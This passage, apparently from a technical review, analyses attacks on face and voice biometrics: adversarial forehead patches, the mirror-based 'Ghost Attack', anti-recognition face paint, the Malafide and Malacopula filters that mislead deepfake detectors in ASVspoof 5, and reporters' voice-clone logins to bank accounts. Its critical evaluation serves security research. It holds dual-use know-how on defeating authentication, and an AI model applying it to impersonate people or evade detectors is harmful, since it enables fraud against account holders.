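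| Patch on the forehead | ArcFace (queried) | FaceNet (not queried) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% |
| Computed patch | 80.7% | 86.4% |

The computed patch did slightly better on FaceNet, which the researchers had not queried. Most of that success may come from a weakness in FaceNet rather than from transfer, because pasting in a stranger's forehead, which needs no computation, fooled it in 68% of cases. The ArcFace result is better evidence for the method because neither simple patch had much effect on that model.

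Ten people then wore the printed patch while walking towards a camera, indoors and outdoors. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of video frames and FaceNet in 92% to 99%. The published results include no physical test of a plain patch or a copied forehead, so they do not show how much of the misidentification came from the pattern and how much from covering part of the face.

Operators can limit how quickly a user may send queries. Sending 10,000 queries takes more than eight hours at 20 a minute, the limit on one large provider's free accounts, but only 17 minutes at ten a second, the default on its paid accounts. These limits don't protect against a pattern that someone has already developed using another model.

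### The Ghost Attack

Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, described a way to mislead face recognition without computing a pattern at all. It uses Pepper's ghost, a nineteenth-century theatre trick in which a sheet of glass reflects a hidden image while the audience looks through it at the stage. Here the glass stands between a camera and a face and reflects a second face, so the camera records a mixture:

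captured image = (1 − R) × real face + R × reflected face

R is the share of light that the glass reflects. The mixture resembles a morph, but it forms in front of the camera instead of in an image file. It is a presentation attack but not an adversarial example.

The researchers used photos of 100 people instead of live participants. They showed the photos on a laptop, reflected other faces from a tablet and filmed the result with a phone. They then ran 8,482 video frames through five face matchers. They claim "high impersonation success rates" in the abstract and give a top acceptance rate of 32.75% in the conclusion. The table breaks down the results at a false match rate of 5%.

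| Matcher | Accepted as someone else | Matched the reflected person | Matched a third person | Still matched the person on the laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 37% |
| AdaFace | 8.4% | 8.4% | 0.0% | 60% |
| buffalo_l | 9.3% | 9.3% | 0.0% | 62% |
| VGG-Face | 26.7% | 6.1% | 20.4% | 56% |
| ArcFace | 32.8% | 6.7% | 25.3% | 57% |

Most of the matches in the headline figure were with somebody whose face was in neither picture, which doesn't help an attacker who wants to enter a particular person's account. The match rate for the intended target never exceeded 9.3%, and at a false match rate of 1% it ranged from zero to 7.3%.

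Both settings are lenient. At a false match rate of 5%, a face compared with 98 strangers would match about five of them by chance. Evaluators often use 0.01%, which is 500 times stricter. Fitzsimmons and Czajka also report that 99 of 100 videos fooled ArcFace, but they counted a video as a success if at least one frame fooled it, and each video supplied about 85 frames.

The evidence for evasion is stronger. Between 38% and 63% of frames no longer matched the person on the laptop, although MagFace also failed to match 15% of pictures without a ghost. A reflection of anything bright might have had a similar effect, and the researchers describe no control in which the glass reflected something other than a face.

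### Screens in place of living people

Fitzsimmons and Czajka say that the same experiments with human subjects would not change their main conclusions. They chose screens because other laboratories can repeat the test more easily, and they argue that the software handled the rephotographed pictures well when there was no ghost. Their results for three liveness detectors, each set to reject 1% of genuine attempts, point the other way:

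| Liveness detector | Laptop screen accepted as live, no ghost | Accepted as live, strongest ghost |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| DeepPixBiS | 89.8% | 79.5% |
| DeepFace | 95.0% | 89.3% |

The researchers label the pictures without a ghost "clean live face", but these were pictures of a laptop screen, one of the most common presentation attacks, and the detectors should have rejected them. The best software in NIST's 2023 test detected all the ordinary photos and screens. The three detectors in this experiment accepted about nine in ten of the pictures without a ghost, and two were less likely to accept the pictures when a ghost was added. The experiment therefore shows that the detectors were poor at recognising screens, but not that the ghost misled them.

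The experiment could not have been run in this form with a good liveness check, which would have rejected the supposedly genuine pictures too. Testing the ghost against such a check requires a live face behind the glass. The check might then accept the mixture, since most of the picture would be real skin, or it might detect the reflected screen. These data are not enough to determine which would happen.

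The same researchers were more careful in another experiment. In *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) used radio interference to distort a phone camera's pictures of faces, which were again shown on a laptop. They wrote that photographing a screen did not matter because they were not assessing liveness checks, which they did assess in the Ghost Attack.

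Using a laptop picture instead of a living face is less of a problem for face matching, because most of the matchers recognised the rephotographed faces without trouble. However, the researchers strengthened the ghost by dimming the picture, and they could not dim a living face in the same way. They also lined up the two faces carefully, which would be harder with a person who moves.

Face paint designed to evade recognition can work much less well on real faces than in edited photos. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) computed striped and chevron patterns and used an image generator to add them to photos. With the best pattern, the average accuracy of ten recognition models fell to 26%. When the researchers painted that pattern on volunteers, average accuracy was 80%. For one model, accuracy was 17% on the generated pictures and 97% on real faces.

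The generated pictures showed different people, and the volunteers' photos were unusually sharp and evenly lit, so living skin may not account for the whole gap. The patterns kept the same ranking, but the change from 26% to 80% is a good reason not to assume that living subjects would give the same results.

The Ghost Attack also misled morph detectors. At their default threshold, three of the four detectors missed nearly all ordinary digital morphs, so their failure on ghosts proves little. After the researchers reset the thresholds to allow 3% false alarms, two detectors caught all 100 digital morphs but missed 20% and 50% of the ghost frames. This suggests detectors trained on digital morphs may not recognise an optical mixture. However, almost none of the mixtures matched both people, so few would have worked as morphs on a passport.

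### How many people wore the patterns

Researchers can test these attacks on people. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes an earlier attack that projected light onto faces and used a pool of 50 subjects, but most of the well-known experiments have been much smaller.

Albert, Delano and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Testing in the Real World*, reviewed seven papers on hats, clothing, patches and eyewear that misled face recognition or software that detects people. Two of the attacks were tested on one person each, and four on three, five, five and ten people. The seventh paper did not give a number. Only three papers reported anything about the subjects' age, sex or race. One was the 2016 glasses paper, whose subjects were its three authors.

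None of the seven papers discussed consent or approval by an ethics board. Only one considered possible harm to participants. It reported recruiting few volunteers because its infrared lights might be a medical risk. The reviewers suggest that some researchers may not have thought of themselves or their friends as study participants. Authors who test their own glasses presumably know what they are agreeing to, so in those cases the narrow sample is a bigger problem than the missing paperwork.

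The reviewers paid particular attention to papers with wide press coverage, so the seven may not represent the whole field. But they are the papers that people outside the field are most likely to have heard of, and several reviewers said activists had asked them about using such methods in dangerous situations.

Small samples are a particular problem for those users. Suppose a pattern fails completely on one person in ten, perhaps because of skin tone or face shape. A test on three people has a 73% chance of including nobody from that group. With 10 people the chance is 35%, and with 20 it is 12%.

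Recent work is better in some respects. Borsukiewicz and colleagues painted the faces of 20 volunteers of African, Asian and European descent and took 1,120 photos. An ethics panel approved the study, the volunteers consented, and the researchers did not release the photos of painted faces. Kaznacheev and colleagues used ten people, no more than the largest sample in the 2020 review, and do not report their ages, skin tones or how they gave consent. Leonenkova and colleagues used three women and two men. They mention consent only for visitors who upload a photo to their demonstration and do not mention ethics review, but they did share their findings with the camera's manufacturer. The Ghost Attack study recruited no participants, but the researchers had permission from the owners of the photo collection they used.

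One of these four studies meets most of what the reviewers asked for. Four papers are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a small laboratory can recruit 20 people and obtain approval, and that others still publish claims about the real world without doing so.

### Protection from surveillance

Researchers often defend evasion as a form of privacy. *Accessorize to a Crime*, by Sharif and colleagues, points out that someone could wear the glasses to avoid excessive tracking by shops, and could plausibly blame any failure of recognition on chance. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020), argues more broadly that governments, employers and landlords can impose face recognition on people who cannot opt out, and that some governments use it against peaceful protesters. Security researchers who call everyone who resists such a system an "attacker"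 therefore take the operator's side, perhaps without noticing.

A pattern that hides a protester from face recognition will also hide a robber. Albert and colleagues accept this in both of their 2020 papers. The software cannot distinguish between the two, and better attacks "work both ways". In their review of wearable attacks, they conclude that individual freedom outweighs the state's interest in security. That is a political judgement, and a reader who trusts the local police more, or fears crime more, could accept every fact in the paper and conclude the opposite.

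Borsukiewicz and colleagues give a more practical answer: misuse of their face paint is not a strong concern because an offender can hide more easily and completely by covering the face. This is true, but a protester can usually do the same. The paint is most useful to people who can't wear a mask, for example because the law forbids it, and striped faces also attract attention. The argument is even weaker for ordinary-looking glasses, whose advantage is that guards may not notice them. The paper also mentions a possible military use for the face paint, and the Luxembourg Army funded the research.

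An unreliable method is a bigger problem for a protester than for someone trying to impersonate an account holder, who may need to succeed only once. A protester has to evade every camera, and continuous filming creates many chances of recognition. If a pattern worked in 70% of frames and the frames were independent, the chance of escaping recognition in all of ten frames would be about 3%. Successive frames are not independent, so the real chance is probably higher, but relying on such a pattern would still be reckless where recognition could lead to arrest.

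In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Hamon and Junklewitz (2023) recommend checking whether others can reproduce a published attack and whether anyone could carry it out under real conditions before treating it as a real threat. They studied traffic signs, but people who hope a pattern will protect them from face recognition also need to know both things.

Widespread evasion could also make surveillance worse. In their paper on politics, Albert and colleagues imagine a government that responds to masks with software that recognises people wearing them, and to adversarial glasses by identifying people from their irises or the way they walk. They use this scenario to argue that companies should refuse to strengthen recognition systems for governments that abuse them. The scenario is also a reason not to rely on evasion as a lasting defence.

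A privacy tool may protect one person by putting another at risk. *Flux-Guard* (2026) describes software that alters a photo so that face recognition matches it to a chosen target instead of the person shown. Its developers tested it on two commercial services, measuring success by how confidently each matched the altered photo to the target. This is impersonation, and if the target is a real person, that person could be blamed for what the user does. Sharif and colleagues raised this concern in 2016 and suggested hiding from face detection altogether, so that the software finds no face to identify. They did this for all 20 photos they tried by digitally adding accessories such as wigs and hats. However, they tested only against an older detector and never with a real person in front of a camera.

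## The ASVspoof 5 trial of voice deepfake detectors

To impersonate someone on the telephone, an attacker needs only speech in that person's voice. *Spoofed speech* is synthetic, converted or manipulated speech made to pass as a real person's. A text-to-speech program generates it from written words, and a voice conversion program changes a recording of one speaker to sound like another. Some of these programs need only a few seconds of the victim's speech.

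The ASVspoof challenges are public contests for software that detects such speech. They grew out of a 2013 conference session on attacks against automatic speaker verification (ASV) and are jointly run by researchers from universities and companies. The fifth, ASVspoof 5, was held in 2024. Its organisers, Wang, Delgado and colleagues, have published three papers with the main title *ASVspoof 5*. The first (2024) lists the scores of every entry, the second (2025) describes the recordings and attacks, and the third (2026) analyses the results and tests some of the best entries on other recordings.

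### Two tasks

In Track 1, teams had to detect spoofed speech. Their software scored each recording, giving higher scores to speech more likely to be genuine, and did not need the speaker's identity. The organisers had in mind someone who clones a victim's voice and posts the result on social media.

Track 2 tested *speaker verification*, or checking a claimed identity by voice. The software received a recording and at least one genuine sample of the claimed speaker. It had to accept genuine recordings of that speaker and reject both fakes and genuine recordings of other people. The organisers assumed that the attacker feeds the fake straight into a telephone line, which makes it an injection attack. Neither track tested recordings played through a loudspeaker to a microphone.

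Speaker verification by itself offers little protection against spoofed speech. The organisers' verifier had an equal error rate of 5.2% when the impostors were ordinary strangers and 32.1% when the speech was spoofed. Random guessing would give 50%.

### Audiobooks, compression and accidental clues

Earlier ASVspoof contests mostly used about 100 speakers recorded in a nearly echo-free studio. For the fifth, the organisers used recordings from LibriVox, a collection of free audiobooks that volunteers read at home on their own equipment, presumably without voice cloning in mind. The organisers divided nearly 2,000 speakers into three groups.

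| Part | Speakers | Genuine recordings | Spoofed recordings | Attack types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 400 | 18,797 | 163,560 | 8 |
| Development | 785 | 31,334 | 109,616 | 8 |
| Evaluation | 737 | 138,688 | 542,086 | 16 |

Teams trained their software on the first part, checked it on the second and received their final scores on the third. No speaker or attack type appears in more than one part, so a detector could not succeed just by recognising programs from its training data. However, seven of the 16 evaluation attacks are filtered versions of other attacks, and several more are variants of programs in the development part, so the set is less varied than 16 unrelated attacks would be.

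The organisers also compressed many of the evaluation recordings, both genuine and fake, with methods including MP3, several telephone formats and Encodec, which uses a neural network.

Accidental differences between real and fake recordings can make a detector look better than it is. Some of the text-to-speech programs, for example, always scaled the loudest point of a recording to the same level. For two of the attacks, that level alone was enough to tell fakes from genuine speech with an error rate below 0.3%. A detector that relied on it would fail if an attacker changed the volume.

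To remove such clues, the organisers gave the recordings the same peak level, trimmed the silence at both ends and cut the speech to a random length between four and ten seconds. Afterwards, telling real from fake evaluation recordings by any one of the five clues they had identified gave an error rate of at least about 40%. They left the clues in the training part to encourage teams to build software that ignores them.

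The speaker's voice was another clue in the training data. *Speaker-Invariant Representation Learning for Spoofing Detection* (2026) describes sorting the training recordings into 32 groups of similar voices, many of which were mostly genuine or mostly fake. A detector could therefore do well in training by learning voices instead of signs of synthesis. Relying on voices would have lowered a team's final score, since the evaluation used different speakers.

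### Tuning attacks against stand-in detectors

The people who made the attacks could first practise against stand-in systems. One group of contributors built eight text-to-speech programs, whose output became the spoofed speech in the training set. The organisers used this speech to train three stand-in detectors, and also set up a stand-in speaker verifier.

A second group built the programs for the other two parts. In each round of practice, these contributors could send up to 500 fakes to an online platform and learn how often the stand-ins were wrong. They could then adjust their programs and try again before cloning the voices of the development and evaluation speakers. This was a black-box attack, because contributors could see the results but not inside the models. It imitates a criminal who cannot get a bank's software but can download something similar.

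Wang and colleagues report that three of the five contributors raised the stand-ins' error rates, over up to seven rounds. One saved many versions of a program during its training and kept the version that most often fooled the speaker verifier. Another chose versions by how well they fooled the detectors, and the third changed the training settings by hand. Most contributors made modest use of the platform, probably because speech programs are designed to sound good and it isn't obvious how to make one deceive a detector. A determined attacker might go further. The organisers can't say how much tuning went into each attack, so an attack's success doesn't show how dangerous that kind of program is in general.

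Two of the stand-in detectors, AASIST and RawNet2, used the same designs as the two official baselines that teams tried to beat. Some of the attacks had therefore, in effect, been tried out on the baselines beforehand, which may partly explain why the baselines did so badly.

### The Malafide and Malacopula filters

For the first time, ASVspoof included adversarial attacks. The organisers passed some of the finished fakes through one or both of two filters. *Malafide* (Panariello, Ge and colleagues, 2023) describes the first, which was designed to mislead spoofing detectors, and *Malacopula* (Todisco, Panariello and colleagues, 2024) describes the second, which was designed to mislead speaker verification.

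A simple filter replaces each point of a sound wave with a weighted sum of the points around it. If every point becomes the average of itself and the one before, a wave that jumps between 1 and −1 at each point turns into silence, while a slow wave hardly changes. Other weights weaken other pitches. For Malafide, a program searches for the weights m that make a detector's scores for a set of fakes x₁, x₂ and so on as high as possible:

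maximise Σ D(m ∗ xᵢ)

D is the detector's score and ∗ means filtering. The search follows the gradient, as it does for adversarial eyeglasses. The filter weakens narrow frequency bands, presumably where the detector finds traces of synthesis. One filter works for all recordings from a given speech program, so an attacker can compute it in advance.

Panariello and colleagues tested Malafide on recordings from the 2019 contest. The most effective filters computed with access to AASIST raised its equal error rate from 0.7% to 13.9%. Filters computed on AASIST, without access to RawNet2, also raised RawNet2's rate from 3.3% to as much as 23.9%. A third detector, built on a large pretrained speech model, was less vulnerable. Filters computed on the other two detectors raised its error rate from 1.0% to at most 3.6%, and filters computed on it directly raised it to as much as 12.3%. When this detector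 was combined with a speaker verifier, even the filters computed on it raised the combined error rate only from 1.5% to 1.6%. A filter strong enough to fool the detector probably distorted the voice so much that it no longer matched the victim's.

Malacopula changes a fake so that its embedding moves closer to the victim's:

minimise 1 − cos(E(F(x)), E(y))

E(F(x)) is the embedding of the filtered fake, E(y) is the embedding of a genuine recording of the victim, and cos is their cosine similarity. Malacopula's filter also works on squares and higher powers of the sound wave. Squaring a pure tone produces one of twice the frequency, so Malacopula can add frequencies that the fake lacked, while Malafide can only strengthen or weaken existing ones. Each filter is tuned to one victim and one speech program.

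The attack also worked on a speaker verifier that Todisco and colleagues had not used to compute the filters, but it badly damaged the sound. Software that estimates how listeners would rate speech on a five-point scale typically gave the fakes between 3 and 4 before filtering and between 1 and 2 after. AASIST detected most of the filtered fakes more easily than the unfiltered versions.

ASVspoof 5 gave similar results. The table shows how the filters changed the equal error rates of the organisers' speaker verifier and the AASIST baseline. Higher rates mean a more successful attack.

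| Speech program and filter | Speaker verifier | AASIST detector |
|---|---|---|
| ZMM-TTS, Malafide | 44.6% → 34.3% | 16.4% → 50.0% |
| DiffVC, Malacopula | 10.0% → 29.3% | 21.0% → 19.5% |
| In-house voice conversion, Malacopula | 15.8% → 34.7% | 31.4% → 27.6% |
| ToucanTTS variant, Malacopula | 27.5% → 37.1% | 17.6% → 27.5% |

The AASIST detector did no better than chance on fakes processed with the Malafide filter, but the filter also made the fakes less convincing as impersonations. The organisers had computed the filter on AASIST, so this was the worst case for that detector. The error rate of RawNet2, another detector, still rose from 22.6% to 57.6% on the same fakes. Malacopula made every attack in the table better at fooling the speaker verifier, but it helped only one get past the detector.

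### What an error costs

Earlier contests ranked detectors mainly by error rates that ignored how common fakes are. For Track 1, the organisers switched to a *detection cost function*, or DCF:

DCF = 1.90 × miss rate + false-acceptance rate

A "miss" here is a genuine recording that the detector rejects, so the miss rate corresponds to the BPCER of liveness checks. The false-acceptance rate is the share of fakes that the detector accepts. Unlike an APCER, this rate pools all types of attack.

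The organisers got the factor 1.90 by assuming that accepting a fake does ten times as much harm as rejecting a genuine recording, and that 5% of recordings are fake. Genuine recordings are then 19 times as common as fakes, and 19/10 is 1.9.

Suppose one detector rejects 2% of genuine speech and accepts 12% of fakes. Its cost is 1.90 × 0.02 + 0.12, or 0.158. Another rejects 8% of genuine speech and accepts 2% of fakes, so its cost is 1.90 × 0.08 + 0.02, or 0.172. The first has the slightly lower cost, although it accepts six times as many fakes. The second would have the lower cost if fakes made up more than about 5.7% of recordings instead of 5%. An operator who expects a different share of fakes should therefore recalculate the costs before relying on the ranking.

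A system that accepts everything has a cost of 1.00. The organisers ranked teams by minimum cost, which is the cost at the best possible threshold, chosen using the correct answers.

### The gain from pretrained models

Fifty-three teams took part. In the *closed* condition, they could train detectors only on the ASVspoof 5 data. In the *open* condition, they could add outside data and large pretrained models, as long as these did not overlap with the evaluation data. The models, such as wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM, had already learned general patterns from large amounts of ordinary speech, and teams trained them further to detect fakes.

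| Track 1 entry | Condition | Minimum cost | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 baseline | Closed | 0.827 | 36.0% |
| AASIST baseline | Closed | 0.711 | 29.1% |
| Best entry (team T32) | Closed | 0.244 | 8.6% |
| Best entry (team T45) | Open | 0.075 | 2.6% |

Comparing the winners mixes the effect of pretrained models with differences between teams, so results from the same team are better evidence. Among the teams that described their systems, nine entered both conditions and used pretrained models only in the open one. All nine more than halved their detection costs in the open condition, and T45's fell from 0.395 to 0.075. Some teams also changed other things between the two conditions, but pretrained models must account for much of such a large and consistent gain. T47, which entered the open condition without a pretrained model, had the same detection cost of 0.266 in both.

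Most of the leading entries combined several detectors. T45's open entry averaged six, so it would take a lot of computing to run on every telephone call. The best entry known to use a single detector had a detection cost of 0.150, twice T45's but well below that of any entry in the closed condition.

The organisers scored Track 2 with a similar cost that also counts strangers:

cost = 1.58 × rejected true speakers + 0.16 × accepted strangers + 0.84 × accepted fakes

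Each term is a rate, and the term for strangers has a small weight because the organisers assumed that few would try. The organisers' speaker verifier had a minimum cost of 0.687 without a spoofing detector, and adding the AASIST detector lowered it only to 0.681. The best closed entry reduced the cost to 0.281 and the best open entry, again from T45, to 0.076. T45's open entry used 12 spoofing detectors but only one speaker verifier. Other leading teams also put most of their effort into detecting fakes, which suggests that ordinary speaker recognition was the easier part.

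Pretrained models also narrowed the gap between filtered and ordinary fakes, but the filtered ones generally remained harder to detect.

### An old synthesiser and a neural codec

In the closed condition, the hardest attack to detect came from MaryTTS, the oldest kind of speech program in the evaluation. MaryTTS cuts recordings of the victim into short pieces and joins them to form new sentences. AASIST had an equal error rate of 60% on these fakes, worse than guessing, and the speaker verifier could not distinguish them from the victim's real speech.

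Detectors probably struggle with MaryTTS because it joins pieces of real speech. All eight attacks in the training data came from neural networks that generate the whole sound wave, and a detector that has learned to find traces of those networks will find none in MaryTTS. People would have less trouble because they can hear the joins. A simpler program of the same kind in the development data sounds so rough that software for estimating sound quality detected its fakes with an error rate of 1.8%. AASIST's error rate was 79%, so it scored most of these fakes as more likely to be genuine than real speech. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest combining quality estimates with spoofing detectors.

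In the open condition, MaryTTS was among the easiest attacks. The analysis of the results doesn't explain the change. Models that have learned how natural speech flows from one sound to the next may detect the joins, but nobody has tested this on the contest entries. The hardest attack was now YourTTS, a neural program that anyone could download already trained. Among the better half of entries, the median cost on its fakes was 0.33. The ranking hid this weakness because it used the cost over all attacks pooled, which was below 0.20 for every one of those entries.

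*Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR* (2026) describes a newer system for the second task that used pretrained models but still had particular trouble with MaryTTS and most of the filtered attacks.

Encodec, alone or after MP3, was the most difficult form of compression for the detectors. In the closed condition, the best entry had a cost of 0.35 on recordings compressed with Encodec, and the second best had 0.55. In the open condition, the top three entries stayed below 0.20, but the median for the better half of entries was 0.26, higher than for the other groups of formats.

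Encodec compresses speech and rebuilds it with a neural network similar to those that generate the sound in modern speech synthesizers, so it can leave similar traces in a genuine recording. In ASVspoof 5, genuine recordings still counted as genuine after Encodec had rebuilt them, though some participants questioned where to draw the line between genuine and fake speech. If phones and messaging services widely adopt neural compression, detectors that look for these traces will reject more genuine callers.

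### Why the best detector failed at a preset threshold

The organisers also calculated each entry's cost at a threshold fixed in advance, because an operator has to set the threshold before the calls come in. T45's open entry, which separated real from fake speech better than any other, had a cost of 1.00 at that fixed threshold, no better than having no detector.

The cause was the scale of its scores. The preset threshold is meant for scores that are *log-likelihood ratios*. Such a score is the logarithm of how many times more likely the evidence would be if the recording were genuine than if it were fake, so a score of 0 means that the evidence favours neither side. To minimise the expected penalty under the contest's weighting of errors, a detector should accept every recording that scores above −log(1.90), or −0.64. The threshold is below zero because the organisers assumed that fakes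 are rare, so a recording can pass even when the evidence leans slightly towards fake.

T45's scores all lay between 0 and 1, apparently because they were probabilities. Every one of them was above −0.64, so at that threshold the system would have accepted every fake. *Calibration* means adjusting scores so that they have the meaning the threshold assumes. Wang and colleagues did this for T45 with a short formula:

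new score = log(y / (1 − y))

Here y is the old score. An old score of 0.9 becomes 2.2, 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.1 becomes −2.2. The threshold of −0.64 now corresponds to an old score of about 0.34, so the system can reject the recordings it rates most likely to be fake. Costs fell sharply across a range of thresholds, without any retraining. The formula keeps the recordings in the same order, so the detector was no better at separating real from fake than before.

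The third-placed team, T27, had calibrated its scores before submitting them. Its minimum cost was 0.094, a little worse than T45's 0.075, but its cost at the preset threshold was 0.138, the lowest of the open entries. Of the 34 open entries, 14 had a cost of exactly 1.00 at that threshold, partly because the organisers encouraged log-likelihood ratios but did not require them or use them for the ranking. A buyer who installed T45's software with the preset threshold would still have had no protection.

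Calibration is harder when the recordings change. *WeDefense* (2026), which presents a toolkit for detecting fake audio, includes a test of calibration fitted on the ASVspoof 5 development recordings. Calibration reduced one detector's detection cost at the preset threshold from 0.417 to 0.224 on the evaluation recordings. The calibrated cost was 0.047 on the development recordings, but poor calibration explains only part of the difference, because the evaluation attacks were also harder to detect. A weaker detector improved only from 0.887 to 0.723, because rescaling scores can't separate real and fake recordings that the detector fails to distinguish.

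Scores are easy to calibrate, so a model whose raw scores are already well calibrated has less of an advantage than it may seem. In *QBFF* (2026), a new detector's raw scores were better calibrated than those of a comparable detector, but they were worse calibrated after the researchers rescaled both sets.

### Results on other recordings

After the contest, the organisers invited the top five open teams to run the same software on other collections. Four accepted, but the winner did not. Each test used 3,000 genuine and 3,000 fake recordings. The table gives the equal error rates.

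| Recordings | T36 | T27 | T23 | T43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.4% | 3.3% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.8% | 10.4% | 12.3% | 10.6% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3% | 17.3% | 16.7% | 26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone | 15.7% | 18.7% | 13.1% | 25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfakes | 11.6% | 10.6% | 14.9% | 14.2% |
| In-the-Wild (58 public figures) | 14.7% | 13.4% | 10.2% | 6.9% |

Better speech programs can't be the main explanation, because the 2015 fakes were nearly a decade old when the contest took place and error rates on them were still above 10%. The older ASVspoof collections mostly use studio recordings instead of audiobooks read at home, and the detectors had probably learned something about the audiobooks as well as the fakes. These error rates are also optimistic, because the threshold was chosen to suit each collection.

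The organisers then trained a detector on different combinations of ASVspoof data and tested it on 14 collections. With the ASVspoof 5 training data alone, its equal error rate across all 14 together was 15.2%. Adding the 2015 data lowered the rate to 12.7%, but also adding the 2019 data raised it to 14.1%. On a collection of fakes made with neural codecs, no combination achieved an error rate below 21%.

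Systems trained on other collections can also do worse on ASVspoof 5. *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (2026) describes a speaker verification system trained on SpoofCeleb. Its detection cost, a measure of error, was 0.04 on SpoofCeleb and 0.40 on ASVspoof 5.

### Newer voice generators

All the speech in ASVspoof 5 is English read aloud from books, and none of the attacks used a commercial cloning service. Speech programs have changed a lot since the contributors made their fakes. According to *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models*, published in January 2026, existing test collections had no fakes from the new types of speech program released in 2024 and 2025.

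*VoxENES 2026* (2026) later introduced a bilingual collection with fakes from recent text-to-speech and voice conversion programs, some built on language models. Eight existing detectors, tested without further training, did substantially worse on it than their results on older collections suggested. The researchers concluded that many detectors rely on fragile traces that newer programs may not leave.

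*Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper in which a vendor promotes its own detector, reports worse results from a test of current audio by the company Podonos. Nine of the 11 publicly downloadable detectors classified between 48% and 63% of clips correctly, when guessing would give about 50%. One of them labelled every clip as fake.

The vendor blames outdated training, since most downloadable detectors were trained on the 2019 ASVspoof data. That is plausible, but accuracy also depends on the threshold. The detector that classified everything as fake may have had the reverse of T45's problem, and rescaling its scores might have helped. The result is also weak evidence about the best ASVspoof 5 entries, which were trained on newer data.

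A 2026 contest imitated the race between attackers and defenders more closely than ASVspoof did. *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes the ImageCLEF task, in which teams built detectors and could also make fakes for the other teams' detectors to find, without revealing their speech programs in advance. Each team that made fakes cloned 16 speakers and earned points for sound quality and for escaping detection, so it had a stronger reason to tune its attacks than the ASVspoof contributors did.

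Human listeners cannot safely replace detection software. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 people judged recordings that included fakes from 138 speech programs. They recognised 71.2% of the fakes, about the same as the 72.9% in a smaller study from 2021. But they accepted only 64.1% of genuine recordings as real, compared with 72.7% in the earlier study. The two studies used different recordings, so the drop may not be entirely due to growing suspicion. Fakes from commercial programs and programs based on language models were the hardest to detect, and listeners recognised 61% to 66% of them.

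Experts also have difficulty with newer synthetic voices. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026) tested forensic voice examiners, who compare recordings for courts, on speech in Czech and a second language. They usually recognised speech from YourTTS as synthetic, although a version of YourTTS was the hardest attack for software in the open condition of ASVspoof 5. Fakes from a 2024 version of ElevenLabs, a commercial service, were harder for the examiners in both languages. They judged that some of these fakes matched the real speaker as strongly as genuine recordings did, and they noticed no sign of synthesis in them.

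## Tests of live bank and phone systems by researchers, reporters and consumer groups

The ASVspoof 5 contest tested detectors on stored recordings, but a bank's telephone line may also check the caller's number, ask for a date of birth, limit the number of tries or pass a suspicious caller to a member of staff. Much of the public evidence on how well these defences work together comes from reporters who attacked their own accounts. Much of the public evidence on face unlock comes from consumer groups that hold a photo of the phone's owner up to the camera.

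### Reporters against voice checks

HSBC launched its Voice ID service in 2016. A customer says "my voice is my password", and software compares the phrase with a recording on file. In 2017 Dan Simmons, a reporter for the BBC programme Click, opened an account and enrolled his voice. His non-identical twin, Joe, telephoned the bank, gave Dan's account details and date of birth, and imitated his voice. According to IBTimes UK's *HSBC voice recognition security system duped by customer's twin brother*, Joe got in on the eighth try. He could see balances and recent transactions and move money between accounts, but could not withdraw any.

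Joe used no synthetic speech, so software that looks for traces of synthesis would have found none. The system also let another Click researcher keep trying after 20 deliberate failures in 12 minutes, Silicon UK reports. HSBC responded by blocking callers after three failed attempts. It also said that Voice ID had cut telephone fraud significantly and was more secure than PINs and passwords.

The new three-try limit helped, but perhaps less than it seems. If Joe had a one-in-eight chance on each try and the tries were independent, the limit would have cut his chance of getting in from 66% over eight tries to 33% over three. A mimic who practises against a recording at home may also do better on the first call than Joe did.

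In 2023, Joseph Cox, a reporter for the technology site Motherboard, tried a synthetic voice on an account at Lloyds Bank. In *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice*, he says he recorded about five minutes of his own speech and used a free online service to clone it. The bank's system rejected the clone several times before accepting it, and Cox also had to supply a date of birth. He could then see balances and a list of recent transactions and transfers.

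Lloyds replied that it knew about the threat and was deploying countermeasures. It said it had not seen a synthetic voice used to defraud its customers and that Voice ID was safer than security questions. Motherboard concluded that, because fraud using synthetic voices was rare, most customers were probably better off with Voice ID if it protected them from more common kinds of fraud, though perhaps not public figures whose voices are widely available online.

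The third test of this kind involved Centrelink, which pays Australian welfare benefits. YourLifeChoices' *Major security threat in government voice recognition* reports that Nick Evershed of Guardian Australia used a clone of his own voice to access his own account in 2023. Cyber Daily's *Free voice AI can be used for Centrelink fraud* adds that four minutes of audio were enough, but doesn't say how many attempts it took. The caller also needed a customer reference number, which appears in Centrelink's letters and which people guard less closely than a password. By the end of February 2023, 3.8 million Centrelink customers and more than 7.1 million Australian Taxation Office customers had used voice verification. Services Australia, the agency that runs Centrelink, continued to tell the public that the system could detect an impostor or a recording.

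In a later BBC test, the reporter Shari Vahl had an expert clone her voice from a radio interview. *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks* reports that the clone got past the voice checks on her own accounts at Santander and Halifax, and worked again when she repeated the test at home. She played the clone aloud to the telephone, so this was a presentation attack, unlike the fakes in ASVspoof 5. She called from the phone number registered to her account, so a criminal would also have needed her unlocked phone. Both banks said that voice checks were more secure than traditional security questions and were only one layer of protection.

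None of these reports mentions an operator that agreed to the test beforehand. The reporters consented to the attacks on their own accounts, but the computers belonged to someone else, and the law may treat an account holder's consent differently from the computer owner's.

### The same services in 2026

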